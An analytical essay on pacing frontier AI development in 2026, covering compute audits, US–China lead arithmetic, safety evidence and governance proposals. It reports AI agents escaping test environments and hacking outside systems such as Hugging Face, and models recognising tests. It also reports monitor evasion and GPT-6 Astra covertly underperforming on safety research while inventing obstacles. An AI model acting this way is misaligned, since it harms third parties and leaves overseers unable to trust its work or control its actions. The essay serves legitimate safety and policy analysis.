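Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a breakdown of their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. In their invented example, a developer that isn't pacing itself uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research. Another 19% serves customers, 4% detects misuse, 2% handles customer requests that the developer later trains on, and 7% is idle. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough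 to detect a large cut in capability research. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% used for other research, so a company could exaggerate its safety research without anyone noticing.

Anthropic has argued for more disclosure, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But it still keeps a lot secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, because details of how a company uses its compute can show competitors which methods work.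 The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

### An invented example of deliberate delay

All the numbers in this example are invented. The United States has a six-month lead, and at full speed each country makes one month of progress every month. American companies slow to half speed while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 12 months.

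Now suppose that 40% of Chinese progress scales with American progress, because Chinese developers distil American models and copy American methods. That part also slows to half speed, and the other 60% doesn't change. China's speed falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The lead then shrinks by 0.3 months every month, and China catches up in 20 months.

Suppose the lead is L months, American companies work at a fraction s of full speed, and a share d of Chinese progress scales with American progress. China then reaches parity after L / ((1 − s)(1 − d)) months. The table gives the results for a six-month lead.

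| American speed | No Chinese dependence | 40% dependence | 80% dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 | 40 | 120 |
| 50% | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 8 | 13 | 40 |

American companies gain the same extra time for safety work however much they slow down. If China doesn't depend on the United States at all, they gain six months, which is their whole lead, whether they slow down slightly for two years or sharply for eight months. With 40% dependence they gain ten months, and with 80% they gain thirty. A three-month lead, closer to what general tests showed in late 2026, would halve each of these gains.

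Nobody knows how much Chinese AI progress depends on American models. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues that if the dependence is heavy, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

The formula is also too simple. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some months after a slowdown began, which would bring parity sooner. But they would have less left to copy as they caught up, which would delay parity.

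Parrack would object that the United States is faster to begin with. If a leading American laboratory's larger supply of compute lets it do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, then halving its speed would still leave it 0.95 times as fast as that counterpart. A six-month lead would then last ten years. But the American lead has not grown as quickly as that advantage implies. If China kept up by copying American work, its dependence on that work would help the United States during a slowdown.

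Slowing down doesn't have to cost a company much money at first. In a paced version of Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls to 20% of compute and the share that serves customers rises to 51%, which gives the company far more compute to sell its existing models. By the square-root rule, research would run at about 55% of its former speed, close to the half speed in the invented example. The company would lose money later if customers left for a competitor with better models.

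The example also assumes a company can choose how long to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, and nobody could say in advance how long that would take. If the necessary research took two years, a six-month lead would run out first unless China also slowed down or depended heavily on American models.

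*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not capture what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. Companies could therefore make their models more capable while staying within a limit on loss, so a limit on loss alone would delay them less than it seemed to and give less protection.

### Delays that safety failures caused

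Carelessness can also cause delays. By July 2026, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks because the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company restored limited access after building new tests and better monitoring, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face caused a longer delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

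In late September OpenAI paused training again after another agent got out of its test environment (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). According to 北京商报, it also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. Some of the compute already used was therefore probably wasted. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training, now without internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The two pauses together lasted about six weeks.

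During the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not quite meet the bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers may therefore have waited only a few weeks longer, but OpenAI still had to pay for a model it never sold.

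Some delays had causes other than carelessness. In August OpenAI slowed down work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking, a concern that better engineering would not have removed. This could be a first for a frontier company, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

These delays also happened because OpenAI chose to stop training. A company with lower standards could have continued after the September escape and released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. Safety failures slow a developer down only if it cares about them, or if customers, courts or governments penalize it for them.

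### Whether pacing could cost no speed at all

Parrack goes further and suggests that pacing "may cost the US little to no speed overall", since going too fast early on can mean finishing later. The main evidence is the weeks OpenAI lost. Parrack also counts the harm to outsiders, since OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations about what its misaligned agents had done.

The length of the pauses roughly indicates how much a company could slow down without losing progress overall, if slowing down let it avoid them. A company that works at full speed but stops completely for six weeks in every half-year makes 20 weeks of progress in 26. A company that never had to stop could match this at 77% of full speed. At half speed, it would fall another seven weeks behind the first company every half-year. Avoiding failures could therefore make up for a mild slowdown, but probably not for the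 half speed in the invented example. The six-week figure overstates the time lost to the pause, because OpenAI continued some smaller experiments while its largest run was on hold, but it also leaves out the abandoned run and the shelved model.

Slowing down also might not prevent such failures. OpenAI had slowed down and strengthened its security before the September escape. It may not have slowed down enough, or it may have needed better engineers and stricter tests more than extra time.

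OpenAI's delays also set the country back less than they set back OpenAI, because when one company stops, its American competitors can continue to advance the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Coordinated pacing would slow all the American companies at once, so it would have to prevent many more setbacks to avoid delaying the country overall.

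Parrack's claim is plausible for a modest slowdown that companies use to fix their security, but unlikely for a large one. Evidence from several companies could refute it. If the fastest developers lost no more time to failed runs, forced pauses and cancelled releases than slower ones did, haste would not be causing the setbacks. If a company cut its capability research, had no serious failures for a year and still fell behind competitors that had not slowed down, avoiding setbacks would not have made up for the slower pace. The clearest test for the country would be a coordinated slowdown of six months or more. The claim would be wrong if Chinese developers gained on American ones about as quickly as the cut in American research speed predicted, even if the slowdown had improved safety.

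## Whether safety work can keep up with AI progress

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI progress had sped up, which leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of models. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI was accelerating their research, and METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic after examining its internal data. There was much less evidence that methods for making models safe, or showing that they are safe, were improving as quickly.

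### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

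*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examined OpenAI's tests of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the right fragment had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by about 17% a year. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

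The factor of seven exaggerates how much overall progress sped up because it understates progress in the earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities.

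The change may also be partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 similarly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

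If OpenAI was only catching up, the loss should soon go back to falling slowly. Another year at the new rate would be hard to explain as catching up. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, which would keep the loss falling quickly for a different and more worrying reason.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence about recursive self-improvement because it covers the whole process of building a model. A small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models.

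METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Work without clear right answers may also have sped up less. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

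Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four takes three units from better methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the speed-up in methods at two to three times.
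2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

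Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits the argument surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) noted in July that two earlier estimates, of about twofold and fourfold gains, both came with strong warnings from their sources. Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code to its products and systems, but that does not mean they were doing eight times as much research.

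The acceleration has a good rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that change to AIs doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning a year later.

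METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more than help from AI in late 2025. Reasoning could have started the acceleration, and help from AI could have kept it going. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI now, so outsiders cannot settle the question. A third doubling at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would be strong evidence against nostalgebraist's account.

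### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI describes similar changes but measures them differently. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

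By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they discover things. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. As agents take over more of the easy work, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck. But the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, and OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

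### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

Faster research today does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop in which better models do more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating without extra compute only if each turn of the loop at least makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

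Davidson thinks the Anthropic findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than expected, but only moderate evidence that explosive progress would follow. The findings rule out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents any large speed-up, since research has apparently already become twice as fast. The shortage could still prevent a tenfold speed-up. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger data centres to discover them.

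Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. If people recognise only months later that the threshold was crossed, they have little time to act on the warning.

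### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in late 2026 of when AGI will arrive differ by more than a decade. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, used a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI". On 25 November he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

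Two days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A forecast by METR's Thomas Kwa fell between them. In February 2026, before the year's acceleration, he used a simple model to project that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. At the other extreme, Brockman declared in September that the AGI era had begun, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

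Safety researchers cannot plan only for 2040, even if they find Erdil's median convincing, because Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A developer that wants to keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1% has to be ready for a scenario that even a leading sceptic considers this likely.

### Agents that got out of their tests

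The incidents of 2026 show how unprepared the developers were. In the best-known one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the agents did follow one limit they had learned, which was not to manipulate people. But they failed to apply the spirit of that training to other actions that were just as clearly out of bounds.

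Parrack lists other such incidents in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to post messages to one another and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. In July it reported that its models had reached three organisations' systems, but it later found that its search had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered after assembling records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

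All four incidents happened in security tests from the same outside supplier. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of poor containment than of bad intentions. But a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage, and a deliberately deceptive model could use the same setup mistake.

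The large search is more encouraging because it makes many undiscovered incidents at Anthropic less likely. But Claude judged the records, so the results are only as reliable as Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts the kind of structured argument that a strong guarantee would need. Its section on misalignment argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects most of its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. If a model did, the report argues, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

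In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or could reliably stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

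An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for low risk matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, a 5% chance that it has a severe misalignment that nobody has found, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.2%. Once models are clearly capable enough, the 10% becomes 100% and the risk rises to 2%, even if alignment and safeguards haven't changed. The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model, and if progress doubles in speed, the argument stops holding in half the time.

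Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR had far more access in its later work on research acceleration, and found more reason for concern about capabilities. The limits of the first review and the later findings are both reasons to be less confident that the August conclusion holds for the December models.

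### Tests and monitors that are becoming less reliable

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to study 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart. Models often noticed that a setting looked fake or that a task was a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well just during the test, so a good score may show only that the model can identify what the testers want.

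Training can also make alignment benchmarks less reliable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether a company has made a model better aligned or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months.

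*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that METR is also finding it harder to measure what public models can do. This weakens the main support for a low estimate of risk, because a developer can't rely on a model's abilities being limited without knowing what they are.

OpenAI's main alternative to behavioural tests is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, so that training does not directly encourage a model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at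 solving problems without writing any.

OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, although mostly when researchers told them to try. It saw no sign that the models hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. So the method still works for many purposes, but it is becoming less reliable.

### A model that did worse on safety research

Plans to use AI for alignment research assume that the AI will do its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives the first strong reason to doubt this. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks whose stated purpose was either safety research or making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier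 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks, for example, involved teaching models to evade monitors, which sounds harmful out of context. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. Instead, it did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

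If the same shortfall affected real research, safety teams would get only about five-eighths as much useful work out of the model as capability teams. They could perhaps make up for that with more compute, but a hidden bias in the results would be much harder to correct, because researchers who don't know that a model has sabotaged an experiment may build on the experiment's conclusions. The finding does not show that Astra wants to prevent alignment, and its objections may even have come from training it to be ethical, but the effect on people who have to rely on its work is much the same.

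### Evidence that alignment is improving

Other results are encouraging. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it didn't have permission to attack. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards in place in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that had just caused the most harm. But OpenAI knew which behaviour it was looking for, and a second OpenAI agent got out of its test environment later in September.

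Anthropic has evidence that alignment training can carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

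The last result suggests that developers can teach a model reasons as well as responses, and that a developer who looked only at the test score could not have told whether the model had learned both. Seven months later Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

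Lindsey's update also reports progress in looking inside models. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its working systems. These monitors could matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, but Anthropic does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be its main defence. Because fully explaining how a model works has proved so difficult, the team has turned to safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

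Pachocki offers a more general reason for hope, which is that some of the most useful alignment methods came out of work on more capable models. For example, researchers could not monitor chains of thought until models produced them. This agrees with Amodei's view that safety researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. It also means that researchers may be able to solve some safety problems only with more dangerous models.

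### Whether anyone can give a strong guarantee now

No developer can yet show outsiders that the chance of catastrophe from its best models is below a stated level, as a strong safety guarantee requires. Anthropic has come closest, because it documented its argument and let METR criticise it. But in its main claims, Anthropic describes the risk in words such as "unlikely" and "low" without stating a limit, and METR did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment.

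Outside checks also go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers a single month, and by December its evidence was about nine months old. Embedded evaluators could keep such checks up to date, but they would still use tests that models can recognise as tests.

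Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Developers can run that many trials to check for ordinary misbehaviour. But a catastrophe might depend on a rare situation that no tester has thought of, and running more trials would not help if the model can tell that it is being tested.

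The developers mostly do not claim that safety work is keeping up. Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This does not mean that a catastrophe is likely with current models, and METR's best guess is that it was not likely with those of July. The evidence supports a judgement that the risk was low, but it does not guarantee safety, and the judgement holds only while the models stay roughly as capable as they were.

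### What an extra year or two would provide

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety research won't catch up. Pacing AI development would help because safety researchers could keep working at full speed while the models they study changed more slowly. They would also have AI to help them. By the square-root rule in Cotra's argument, ten times as much labour with the same compute would make safety research about three times as fast, so an extra year would produce about as much research as three years at the old speed. That assumes the models do honest work on safety, which OpenAI's experiment puts in doubt.

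Some of the gaps look small enough to close in two years. Developers could fix test environments that connect to the internet by mistake, find out why Astra underperformed, and measure how often monitors catch deliberately planted misbehaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team already plans around an 18-month horizon. Evaluators could also follow the same models for long enough to learn whether their earlier predictions were right, which hardly anyone can do when a new model arrives every few months.

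Other gaps may not close. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour in training will carry over to new situations, and Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, evidence from today's models supports only weak conclusions about much more capable ones. Anthropic warns in its own report that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as developers scale it up.

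Companies would also have to use the extra time for safety. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59% within a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Companies that had reached a limit on pretraining could also spend the time finding better ways to train, as Kaplan warns. After a year of this, they would have slightly safer models and many new methods ready to use.

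An extra year or two would therefore probably reduce the risk meaningfully, as Amodei argues. If companies held models near their present level and used the time well, they could plausibly give a strong guarantee that those models were safe, because good containment and monitoring can make up for imperfect alignment while a model is not much more capable than the people watching it. A similar guarantee for superintelligence is unlikely within two years. Containment would be much less effective, so developers would need to know that the system was aligned, and no current method can show that. Even a guarantee for models near the present level would take more time than the current American lead alone would provide.

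## Whether American companies can be held to a safe pace

Even the current American lead over China will help safety only if American companies choose to use that time for safety work, and each company's closest competitors are also American. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose Anthropic leads OpenAI by two months and the Chinese company Moonshot by eight. If Anthropic delays its next model by three months, it falls a month behind OpenAI but stays five months ahead of Moonshot.

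Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet keep going at full speed because it can't be sure the others will slow down too. For all of them to slow down, companies need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating. By December 2026 they had started to build the checks, but no American authority could punish a company for going too fast.

### Restraint and pressure in late 2026

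Companies did slow down in late 2026. OpenAI stopped frontier training for about six weeks in total and shelved a finished model, and Anthropic postponed its next generation of models. Basu reports that Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

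Amodei thinks competition can encourage caution, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, so a race to match them would not be enough.

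Plenty of evidence points the other way. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. On 29 September, while Altman was presenting products meant to make AI more independent, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

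Some employees have given up on changing their companies from inside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

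Robinson's criticism matters especially because outsiders used those safety reports to judge OpenAI's models. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations draw public attention, but if the most worried people all go, fewer will be left to object to risky decisions.

The companies also need money. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% in the second, and that it made an operating loss. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can't pay for that without growing a great deal, and better models are its main way to grow.

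Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Its new shareholders have almost no formal control. A trust elects most of the board, and the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Shareholders can still sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not object to it at first, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

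### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, did not sign.

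The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The companies committed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
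2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These measures could help. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss warnings, a board committee that heard from the safety staff and an outside auditor would have made that harder.

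But the accord sets no deadline for building the four layers and no penalty for a company that never builds them. It also gives no outsider the power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that problems are "remediated", but the company decides what counts as a remedy. Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company may improve its models.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and conceded that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

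### The antitrust obstacle

Competing companies take a legal risk if they discuss the pace of development with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal in itself, whatever its benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. Customers who won a lawsuit could collect three times their losses.

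Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Trump's signature on the accord might not protect the companies either. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity.

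Companies can still legally slow down on their own or lobby together for legislation. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against the harm to competition, so agreeing on a common test for dangerous models is much safer legally than agreeing on a common pace. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

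A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. It would also answer Sacks's accusation that the companies want to form a cartel.

### Amodei's five principles

Having called in September for slower progress, Amodei used his November essay to outline such a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and would follow five principles:

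1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
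5. Models that reach certain levels of capability cannot go ahead in training or deployment until safety and security have improved to match.

The law would therefore apply to models long before customers could use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this. Tests before release come too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and a misaligned model that only employees were using could sabotage its successor.

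Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also writes that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it obeyed the law. Sacks objected to letting an approval process override product liability, and Amodei isn't asking for that.

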